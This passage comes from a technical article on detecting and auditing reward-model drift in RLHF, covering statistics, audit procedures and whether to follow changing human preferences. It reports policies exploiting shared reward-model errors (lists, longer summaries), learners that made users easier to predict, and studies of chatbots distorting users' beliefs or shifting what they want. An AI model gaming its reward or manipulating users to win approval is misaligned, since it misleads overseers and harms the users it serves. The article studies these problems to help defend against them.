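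However, the reward models also shared errors, and the policies exploited them. About 8% of the labelled chat answers contained a list, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. All the ensemble's members rewarded these habits, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the errors. In the length example, any number of reward models could learn "longer is better", and they would all overrate a 400-word answer.

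Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. Let $q$ be an answer's true quality, $c$ an error that all $J$ judges share, and $u_j$ an independent error made only by judge $j$. The judge's score is

$$r_j = q + c + u_j.$$

For the error of the average score, $\bar e$, and the disagreement $D$ (the variance among the judges' scores), this gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j).$$

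The shared error $c$ appears in the first formula but not in the second. Adding judges reduces the effect of their individual errors but not of the shared one. A better statistical method can't recover the shared error from the scores either, because an answer one point better with a shared error one point lower would receive the same scores. Finding it requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

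Adding judges may therefore bring in little new information. If the average correlation between judges' errors is $\rho$, then $J$ judges are worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were worth about 1.5. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure could be higher, since the researchers measured errors against another reward model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors shared by all the judges.

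*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided this problem by using items that each had labels from 100 people. Nine language-model judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. The panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been, and the best single judge did at least as well as the panel. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but the deficit also appeared on a test of preferences between answers. Using judges from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

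### Measuring distance from the labelled data

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models fail when the policy produces answers so unlike the labelled ones that all the models extrapolate in the same way. Measuring how far an answer is from the labelled ones could still help detect such answers, even if every model gives them the same high score.

Xu and colleagues built an uncertainty measure into a model that compares two answers directly. They trained it on 6,766 labelled pairs and tested it on two public benchmarks. Uncertainty was higher on the benchmarks than on the original data, and the model misranked uncertain pairs more often. Sending the most uncertain 9% of pairs in one benchmark to a stronger language-model judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 89.2%, while sending the same number of random pairs raised it only to 87.5%.

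This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use uncertainty to choose which pairs people should judge. Earlier evidence was less encouraging. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing pairs to label by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. However, Gleave and Irving trained on the new labels, while Xu and colleagues corrected individual verdicts.

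Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance inside the reward model. They train it to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, then represent each answer by the model's compressed internal state $s$. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as the mean and covariance of the starting policy's answers, the squared distance is

$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

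The method gives more weight to deviations in directions where the original answers varied little. It flags an answer if fewer than 1% of the original answers would be expected to lie that far out, and it tracks the share of answers flagged. When four language models were trained with a standard reward model, that share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

The flagged answers tended to be those that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model. But GPT-4 was looking for known habits, such as repetition and excessive caution, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would catch a new habit. The method also depends on the special training, since outliers in an ordinary reward model were more scattered and didn't reliably indicate exploitation.

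For developers who can see only a reward model's scores, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* proposes an energy score, $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, for two answers with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. Low energy normally indicates familiar data. Relying on the energy score is risky while a policy is in training, because answers that the reward model overrates have high scores, and their low energy makes them look familiar. Adding 10 to both scores also lowers the energy by 10 without changing the predicted preference.

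No method for estimating a reward model's uncertainty is yet a clear default. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of one model, and a Bayesian method. None was best across all datasets and model sizes, and larger models tended to be overconfident. Starting from a model already trained to score answers often mattered more than the choice of method. The comparison used a fixed benchmark, so it doesn't show how reliable the uncertainty estimates are on answers from a policy being trained to raise the score.

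### False alarms under repeated testing

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. For a developer who runs an independent test every week for a year in which nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93.$$

If nothing has drifted, a weekly test at the 5% significance level will produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, with a 93% chance of at least one. The 93% assumes that the tests are independent, so it changes somewhat if they reuse the same labelled answers, but the average stays the same. Testing five signals each week raises the average to 13, and a team that investigates 13 false alarms a year may stop investigating.

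The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a level of 0.096% for each of 52 weekly tests. The permutation test then needs at least 1,039 shuffles, because with 999 the smallest possible p-value is 0.1%, which is too high to ever trigger an alarm. This correction makes gradual changes hard to detect, since each week's data must provide very strong evidence on its own. It also covers only the number of tests planned in advance.

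Sequential tests accumulate evidence across weeks. One version works like a series of bets. A classifier trained on earlier data receives one old answer and one new one, neither used before, in random order and predicts which is new. The developer starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 after each correct prediction and by 0.8 after each wrong one, and raises an alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

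If nothing has changed, every guess has a 50% chance of being right, so the stake's expected value stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to at most 5%. The developer can therefore use 20 as the alarm threshold and check as often as they like, for as long as the system runs, with at most a 5% total chance of a false alarm. If the answers do change and the classifier guesses right 60% of the time, the stake grows by about 2% per guess and takes roughly 150 guesses to reach 20. Smaller changes require smaller bets and more guesses. At 55% accuracy, multiplying the stake by 1.2 after a right guess and 0.8 after a wrong one produces no growth, while multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9 would bring it to 20 after about 600 guesses.

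The same principle can be used to test for harm instead of any change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents a method that raises an alarm only when a chosen measure of error has worsened by more than a set tolerance, but measuring error requires labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses the same problem without them. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, describes the 2024 paper's approach as training a second model to estimate the first one's errors, and notes that such a second model can drift too. A reward model and the model estimating its errors might both fail on the same unfamiliar answers.

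*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors the average error since deployment, which can delay an alarm. If a reward model has been 70% accurate for 40 weeks and then drops to 60%, its average accuracy ten weeks later is still 68%. Restarting the average after each retraining round limits this delay.

### What these tests cannot detect

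A shift can be real and statistically significant but harmless. Solozobov cites a 2022 study of supply-chain models in which every test for a change in distribution was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice. During policy training, a sensitive test will nearly always find a shift, just as the PSI does. A detected shift justifies having people judge a sample of the new answers, but it is a weak reason to replace the reward model.

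In the opposite and worse case, preferences change but the prompts and answers don't, and neither these tests nor the PSI can detect it. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still raise an alarm 5% of the time, as if nothing had changed. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a similar result for models that rank shares. When only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, no statistic based on the model's scores alone detects the change better than chance, even with more data, better embeddings or larger ensembles.

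Solozobov demonstrated the limit on 1.37 million loans from the US company Lending Club. Altering the applicants' characteristics raised the PSI for those features by as much as 1.84, but altering only which loans defaulted didn't change the readings of the four monitors at all. This was certain in advance because none of the monitors used repayment data, but someone who didn't know that could easily be reassured by four steady lines on a dashboard.

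Without labels, a change in preferences can be detected only if it also changes the inputs, a limit that *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes for drift in general. For example, users who tire of chatty introductions may start adding "just the recipe" to their prompts. A test on prompts could detect that, but it would miss users who tire of the introductions without changing their prompts.

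## Auditing with fresh labels to find the cause

Only people can show whether preferences have changed, so a developer eventually has to pay for new judgements. Judgements of the policy's current answers show how accurate the reward model is now, but not why its accuracy fell. If the same people also rejudge old answers, the developer can tell a change in preferences from a change in the answers the reward model has to score.

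### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of current prompts, from live use or from the training run.
2. Have the current policy write two answers to each prompt, with the same generation settings as in training.
3. Add the reference pairs, a fixed set of old prompts and answers that people labelled when the developer built the reward model, and that the developer kept out of its training data.
4. Shuffle the new pairs and reference pairs together, and randomise which answer appears on the left.
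5. Have the same raters judge both kinds in the same period, following the original instructions.
6. A few days later, show raters some of the pairs again with the answers in reverse order.
7. Score every pair with the reward model and compare its rankings with the raters' choices.

The sample in step 1 has to be random. Answers flagged by an uncertainty measure are useful for finding faults, but the reward model's accuracy on them will be lower than its overall accuracy, so they need a separate tally. Using one pair per prompt keeps the labels close to independent.

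*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a similar repeat test, with a long delay and reversed order. It also included catch items, in which the two answers are identical, so a rater who calls one much better probably isn't reading them.

### Reading the three accuracy figures

Suppose an audit gives these results (the numbers are invented):

| Pairs | Labels | Reward model's accuracy |
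|---|---|---|
| Reference pairs | Original | 74% |
| Reference pairs | New | 71% |
| Current pairs | New | 62% |

Accuracy has fallen by 12 points. The top two rows differ only in their labels, which suggests that preference change caused three points of the drop. The bottom two rows have the same raters and period but different pairs, which suggests that the new pairs caused the other nine.

To divide the nine points further, the developer can have the current policy answer the old prompts and pay for labels on those answers too. If accuracy on them were 65%, six of the nine points would come from the policy's new answers and three from the new prompts.

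The table has no row for current pairs with original labels, because nobody could judge those answers before they existed. That matters because preferences may have changed more on the new pairs than on the old ones. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in a model's average loss into the same two causes, but in the opposite order. It changes the inputs first and then the outcomes:

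$$\mathbb{E}_1[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_0[\ell] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_0]-\mathbb{E}_0[Z_0]}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_1-Z_0]}_{\text{outcomes}}.$$

Here 0 is the old period, 1 is the new period, and $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ are the average losses on a given input in those periods. The missing row is $\mathbb{E}_1[Z_0]$. If users have come to dislike a page of tips after each recipe, and no reference pair contains such a page, the whole effect will appear under "new pairs" in the audit.

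Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) conclude in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can be measured only on inputs common to both datasets. Their example is a model that predicts employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Comparing similar people in the two states shows how much of the drop comes from differences in their employment rates. This comparison is impossible for people in Maryland who have no counterpart in West Virginia.

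They find the inputs common to both sets with a classifier that separates old inputs from new, like the one used earlier to detect output shift. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, they weight each old input by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new input by the probability that it is old. In an audit, this gives the most weight to reference pairs that resemble current ones. If hardly any do, the three-point figure applies to a kind of answer that the policy no longer writes.

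Fresh labels can reveal a large drop in a reward model's accuracy. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 was 72.5% accurate on the September batch, but 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% accurate on the October, November and December batches. Retraining brought accuracy on each new batch back to between 72% and 74%.

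Meta kept its labelling guidelines nearly constant, and the December reward model was still 74.2% accurate on the September batch. The old and new labels were therefore compatible, which suggests that the new pairs caused most of the decline in accuracy. This evidence is indirect, because a large reward model could learn one preference for September's style of answer and a different one for December's. The report gives no new labels for the September pairs, which would have shown whether the labellers' preferences had changed.

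### Correcting for closer pairs

The nine-point drop may still overstate the reward model's decline. As a policy improves, its two answers to a prompt tend to be closer in quality, which makes them harder for both people and reward models to rank.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, breaks down the helpfulness reward model's accuracy by how much better raters judged the chosen answer to be. Accuracy was 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% on "better", 60.9% on "slightly better" and 54.7% on "negligibly better / unsure". The share of near-ties grew over successive batches as the policy improved. If the four groups made up 40, 30, 20 and 10% of pairs at first and 10, 20, 30 and 40% later, overall accuracy would fall from 70.2% to 61.7% even though accuracy within each group stayed the same.

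The repeated pairs in step 6 allow a correction. Let $a$ be the share of repeated pairs on which raters agree with themselves. If slips are equally likely on every pair and unrelated to the reward model's errors, the reward model matches the raters' settled view with probability

$$m = \frac12 + \frac{\text{accuracy} - \frac12}{\sqrt{2a-1}}.$$

This extends the earlier calculation of the best possible accuracy from repeated verdicts. The audit's interpretation now depends heavily on how consistent the raters were on the current pairs (again with invented numbers):

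| Pairs, all with new labels | Accuracy | Raters' repeat agreement | Match with settled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pairs | 71% | 80% | 77% |
| Current pairs, if raters are equally consistent | 62% | 80% | 65% |
| Current pairs, if raters are less consistent | 62% | 68% | 70% |
| Current pairs, if raters are barely consistent | 62% | 60% | 77% |

In the last case, the reward model is as good on the new pairs as on the old ones, and the raters' inconsistency explains all nine points, so retraining would waste money.

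The three points attributed to preference change need the same check. If raters' agreement with themselves on the reference pairs had dropped from 80% to 73% since the original labelling, that alone would lower accuracy from 74% to 71%. A developer who never measured repeat agreement at the start can't rule this out.

The correction is rough, because slips and reward model errors both concentrate on close pairs. Comparing accuracy separately for strong and weak preferences is a useful cross-check. Accuracy also needs to be measured separately for each topic. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, agreement between experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. A shift in prompts from law to the arts would therefore lower measured accuracy even if the reward model were no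 worse.

Agreement figures are easily misread as showing that a reward model has little room to improve. The same paper compares its model's 65.7% accuracy with the experts' 71.4% agreement with one another and concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. By the earlier calculation, a perfect model could match up to about 83% of these labels, so the model could have room to improve by up to about 17 points, rather than the 6 this comparison suggests.

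Collecting several labels per pair reduces the noise. In *CharacterFlywheel*, training a reward model left its accuracy unchanged at 59.0% on test pairs with one label each, but raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where three raters agreed. Testing only on single labels would have missed a real improvement. However, unanimous pairs are easier than average, so 70.9% overstates the model's accuracy across all pairs.

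### How many labels an audit needs

To detect a fall from a known accuracy $p_0$ to $p_1$, the number of labels needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

For a one-sided test at the 5% level, $z_\alpha = 1.645$. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, $z_\beta = 0.842$.

| Fall from a known 74% to | Labels needed |
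|---|---|
| 72% | 3,020 |
| 71% | 1,350 |
| 69% | 490 |
| 64% | 130 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. For each batch of Llama 2 preference data, Meta held out 1,000 pairs for testing, enough to detect a fall of about 3.5 points from a known accuracy of 74%. On a topic with only 100 labels, accuracy would have to fall by about 11 points to be detected.

The formula treats 74% as exact. If that figure was estimated from a sample the same size as the new one, detecting a fall to 69% takes about 1,000 labels in each sample.

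The standard error for reference pairs has a different formula, because the same pairs carry both sets of labels. Only pairs whose verdict changed can alter the reward model's accuracy. If a share $d$ of the verdicts on $n$ pairs changed, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. If 32% changed, as happened when people judged chatbot answers again after three days, the standard error with 500 reference pairs is 2.5 points, so the three-point fall in the example could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a fall of that size would take about 2,200 pairs. With 500 pairs of each kind, the nine-point difference is three standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

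An audit of this size can therefore identify a large effect of new pairs, but it can rule out only a large change in preferences. Developers who repeat the audit every month can pool the reference results over several months and use a sequential test to limit false alarms.

### Choosing and replacing reference pairs

A developer should draw most of the reference pairs at random from the original labelled data, before looking at the labels. If the developer chose only pairs that the reward model ranked correctly, its accuracy would start at 100% and be certain to fall with fresh labels, because some of the original labels were mistakes that happened to match the model's ranking. Choosing only pairs with unanimous labels creates a milder version of the same problem.

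A smaller set of answer pairs, counted separately, can target habits whose appeal is likely to fade, such as chatty introductions and stock phrases. The two answers in each pair should differ in that habit and as little else as possible. If raters used to choose the chatty recipe and now choose the plain one, the developer learns that a preference has changed and which one it is.

Some pairs are useless for this purpose. Raters have no real preference between two replies to "Hello", so their labels will vary whether or not tastes change. Questions about current prices or office-holders are also poor choices, because an answer can become wrong while people's standards stay the same.

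Even good reference pairs become less useful over time. Raters may remember them, and developers who check a reward model against the same pairs every month will start to choose models that happen to do well on them. The answers also become outdated, and once people reject nearly all of them, further rises in people's standards no longer show up in the acceptance rate. Comparisons between two answers that nobody would want also reveal little about current preferences.

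Replacing the whole set of pairs at once would make it hard to compare later results with earlier ones. It is safer to retire perhaps a quarter of the pairs at a time and have raters judge the replacements alongside the outgoing pairs, so that the old and new pairs have labels from the same period. Each round of replacement adds some error, which is a reason to keep a small core of pairs unchanged for as long as possible.

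### Asking for a choice and a verdict separately

Raters should choose the better answer in every pair and separately say whether each answer is acceptable. If "both are bad" is one of the options, as on Chatbot Arena, a rater who picks it gives no preference. As standards rise, more pairs are left without a preference, so the reward model's accuracy is measured on a changing selection of pairs.

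Llama 2's raters had to choose between two answers, and for the safety data they also recorded which answers were safe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the safety pairs. The choice alone would have marked one answer in each of those pairs as preferred without showing that it was unsafe. The main drawback of a forced choice is that it produces a winner even when the rater sees no difference. Asking how strongly the rater prefers the chosen answer deals with this problem.

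Reference pairs matter even more for the acceptability verdicts than for the choices. Suppose people accepted 80% of both the reference answers and the policy's answers last year, and now accept 65% of the reference answers and 75% of the policy's. The policy appears to have become five points worse, but it has gone from level with the reference answers to ten points ahead of them. Similar adjustments removed most of the apparent decline of unchanged models on Arena.

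If people find answers less acceptable but still make the same choices between them, the reward model's rankings remain valid, though the change affects any fixed score threshold. In *CharacterFlywheel*, for instance, the highest-scoring of several answers enters the training data only if its score passes such a threshold. When standards rise, some answers that people would now reject still pass.

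### New raters and new instructions

A change in who labels the data can look the same as a change in preferences. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on 2,885 pairs where both raters within each group agreed. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. If a reward model had matched the crowdworkers on 74% of those reversed pairs, switching to experts would lower its accuracy by $0.092 \times (0.74 - 0.26)$, or about four points, which is more than the supposed preference change in the worked example.

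The overall results did not show this, because both groups ranked the six language models in the same order. A stable leaderboard is therefore no evidence that the individual labels a reward model learns from have stayed the same.

Raters' instructions and tools also affect their labels. When *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its instructions, raters contradicted one another less often on comparisons, with the non-contradiction rate rising from 0.63 to 0.75. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared three ways of collecting labels. Data from raters who saw only the conversation and two answers improved a reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when raters also had guidelines and notes on each task, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models. A rater who can look things up may reject a confident answer that last year's rater accepted, even if their preferences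 are the same.

The remedy is to change one thing at a time. If the labelling company changes, some old and new raters should judge the same reference pairs in the same week. If the instructions must change, a random half of the raters should keep the old version for one more audit. Both comparisons require a record of who gave each label and under which instructions. Jha had to abandon two other public datasets, one because no two people had rated the same item and the other because it didn't identify its raters.

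Using a fixed language model as the rater avoids staff turnover, but the audit would miss changes in human preferences because the model's preferences wouldn't change with them. The model's verdicts can also be inconsistent. Jha tested three such judges, which reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. One gave the same verdict only 47% of the time when only the output format changed.

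### Why a held-out set or a benchmark can't replace the audit

Accuracy on a held-out set from training time will always be 74%, because the reward model, the pairs and the labels are all fixed.

A public benchmark at least contains different pairs, but they come from other models, prompts and raters. *Llama 2*'s helpfulness reward model was 80.0% accurate on a public dataset of forum posts and 63.2% accurate on Meta's own helpfulness pairs, which resembled what it had to score.

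*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* measures how far accuracy on one dataset carries over to others. It uses three public datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, trains a reward model on each, and tests it on the others in the same group. These are the helpfulness results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on each dataset's original labels:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
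|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The HelpSteer3 model loses 18.3 points on Anthropic Helpful. Even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% there, so 6.7 of the 18.3 points reflect a harder or noisier test, and the other 11.6 reflect the mismatch. Across all the datasets and two model families, the mismatch lowers scores by an average of 5.2 points.

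The study is mainly about large reward models that learn from a smaller model's labels. Its proposed training method, ANCHOR, keeps the large model's internal states close to those it had before training. With ANCHOR, replacing the original labels with the smaller model's added only 0.2 points to the loss on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 1.2 for ordinary training. The 5.2-point loss remained, so better use of the old data did little to address the mismatch itself. The study can't separate the effects of the differences between its datasets, including length. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. An audit can at least separate the effect of new pairs from that of new preferences, by having the same raters label new pairs and by collecting new labels for the same pairs.

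A good benchmark score also doesn't establish that a reward model suits a particular policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models and found that benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with results when each model picked the best of 16 answers. But among 17 reward models used to train the same policy with reinforcement learning, those with middling and high scores produced similarly good policies, as long as the reward model matched the policy. Performance dropped sharply when the two had started from different models, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used to train the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. The paper therefore advises developers to train their own reward model using a top scorer's recipe, rather than download the finished model.

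Other papers also found that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to the quality of the policy it trains. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies. In *R-Align* (2026), two language-model judges had similar scores on three benchmarks, but the policy trained with one improved steadily, while the quality of the policy trained with the other collapsed even as its reward kept rising. A benchmark matched to the reward model's use can predict policy quality much better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on the paper's own benchmark of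 cultural awareness explained more than 60%.

The audit is an extreme case of such matching, but it still measures accuracy, which counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors hardly affect training and a few help it. Its alternative measures, which weight errors by their likely harm, usually predicted the policy's quality better than accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak. A developer should therefore also read the pairs in which the reward model scored the answer raters rejected furthest above the one they preferred. Scattered mistakes may do little damage, but if the overrated answers all end with a page of tips, training will make such endings more common.

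## Deciding which changes in preference to follow

An audit can confirm that people now judge the reference pairs differently, but the developer still has to decide whether the reward model should change too. If users of the cooking assistant no longer like chatty introductions, following them seems harmless. If they have come to prefer recipes without the warning about undercooked chicken, many developers would hesitate to follow them, even though an audit can measure both changes equally well.

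### Four positions

One position is that developers should follow current preferences. People are entitled to change their minds, and a developer that keeps last year's standard overrules its own users. Users often have good reasons for the change, such as noticing invented references that they used to miss.

But people may not have a single current preference to follow. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes a four-week trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI every weekday. Relationship-seeking versions of the AI had an early lead in appeal over relationship-avoiding ones, and it had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet the people who used the relationship-seeking versions ended the month more interested in future AI companionship, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. A reward model trained on ratings of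 each conversation would come to reward warmth less over time, while one trained on people's stated wishes for the future would come to reward it more.

A second position is to keep a fixed standard, such as written guidelines from a particular date. This makes scores comparable from year to year and keeps rules that users might vote to remove, like the chicken warning. But it also preserves the mistakes and tastes of whoever wrote the standard. It also doesn't save the cost of labelling, because people still have to apply the old guidelines to new kinds of answer.

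A third position is to follow only the changes that persist after people reflect or get better information. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) offers a practical version, in which a language model leads users through a dialogue that helps them work out what they value. It cites consumer research in which people who reflected on trade-offs expressed more stable preferences. But reflection takes time, and the AI leading the dialogue could steer them towards a particular answer.

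The last position is to report two scores, one for current preferences and one for a fixed standard. Suppose raters prefer a new policy to the old one in 60% of comparisons when they follow their own taste, but in only 45% when they apply last year's guidelines. A single score would hide that conflict. But training needs a single reward, so somebody still has to choose how to weight the two scores.

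A developer can follow current preferences on some matters and a fixed standard on others. Following current preferences makes sense for tone and format, where users are the best judges and mistakes are easy to reverse. A fixed standard is safer for factual accuracy and warnings about danger. Reporting scores under both is worth the extra work wherever they could differ.

### Legitimate and arbitrary changes

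*Moral Change or Noise?*, the study of repeated kidney-allocation choices, argues that AI should follow legitimate changes in preference, which come from better reasoning or newly adopted values, and ignore arbitrary ones, which come from fatigue or a lapse of attention. But the same data often fit both explanations.

Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their earlier choices are the better guide. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices, in which case their later choices are the better guide. Others kept weighing many facts and contradicted themselves. If they hadn't formed a view yet, the researchers should keep asking. If they wanted to consider each case afresh, an AI could follow their current choices and point out the inconsistencies.

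The paper acknowledges that choices alone rarely show why a person's preferences changed, even with repeated sessions, and calls for data on people's reasons. For reward models, the simplest way to collect this data is to ask raters for a short comment whenever they reverse a verdict on a reference pair. A comment such as "the second answer invents a source" supports following the change. However, comments are weaker evidence than they seem, because people can invent reasons for careless choices.

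Ghafouri and colleagues list two signs of a genuine preference besides consistent verdicts. It fits the person's related views, and it predicts what the person does. For example, a rater who says they prefer short recipes should tend to pick them when cooking. These checks help separate a preference from noise, but they can't show where the preference came from. Someone misled by an AI may hold the new view firmly and act on it.

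### When the AI caused the change

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call this problem auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm's own behaviour changes its inputs. For example, a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its readers more predictable. It might drive away the readers who are hard to predict, which is a covariate shift, or change what the remaining readers like, which is a preference change.

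The changes an algorithm causes in people can be good. A working collision alarm makes drivers brake, which prevents the collisions it predicts. Krueger and colleagues also accept changes in preference that come from good arguments or evidence. They worry about training that rewards an algorithm for changing people when its designers never intended it to.

They tested this with a simple prediction task in which a deliberately bad guess now made later targets easier to predict. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best, and learners often began to exploit it. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could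 benefit from the changes it had made, solved the problem in the simple tasks but not in the recommender.

A chatbot developer who releases two candidate models, waits a month and keeps the one with the higher approval is running an outer loop, perhaps without calling it one. The chosen model may have higher approval because it made its users easier to please, even if the reward model scored only one answer at a time. This is an inference from small simulations by Krueger and colleagues, who didn't test language models.

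The four-week trial provides direct evidence that AI can change what people want. The researchers randomly assigned people to the relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding versions, so the versions caused the difference in demand for companionship. The trial measured demand at the end of the four weeks, so it can't show whether the effect lasts after people stop using the AI. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

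People's approval is a poor guide to whether such influence is welcome. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that risked distorting the user's beliefs, replacing their moral judgement or taking over personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe risk occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

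Some users who had sent messages written by the AI regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to express those beliefs. Sharma and colleagues could see regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they probably missed some. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the riskier answer and didn't reliably discourage this kind of influence.

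### Carroll and colleagues' analysis

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what an AI should maximise if it can change the person whose preferences it serves. Reinforcement learning normally models a task as a series of states, in each of which the policy takes an action and receives a reward from one fixed function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ now affects both what happens next and who judges it:

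$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad \text{reward} = R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

In a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the reward depends on the person's state, $\theta$, which can change. The reward formula doesn't specify whether to use the person's state at the start, now, at the end, or some other $\theta$. If no policy is best for every $\theta$ the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to make a value judgement.

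In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them and rates the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three steps total $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, which beats leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing. If the changed person would give higher average ratings than the original person ever could, maximising ratings over a long enough period favours the change.

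They compare eight definitions of what an aligned AI should maximise:

| Definition | What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, as the person rates it at the time | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Everything, as the person rates it at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Everything, as the person would have rated it at the start | Locks in old views, and may still change people |
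| Natural shifts reward | Ratings from the views the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on improving those views, and may still change people |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, provided that views develop as they would have without the AI | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Only the immediate rating | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
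| Privileged reward | Ratings from one view chosen as correct | Someone must choose it, and the AI may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Only policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Often leaves only doing nothing |

An AI that serves someone's initial preferences can change them. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI serving that ambition pushes him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

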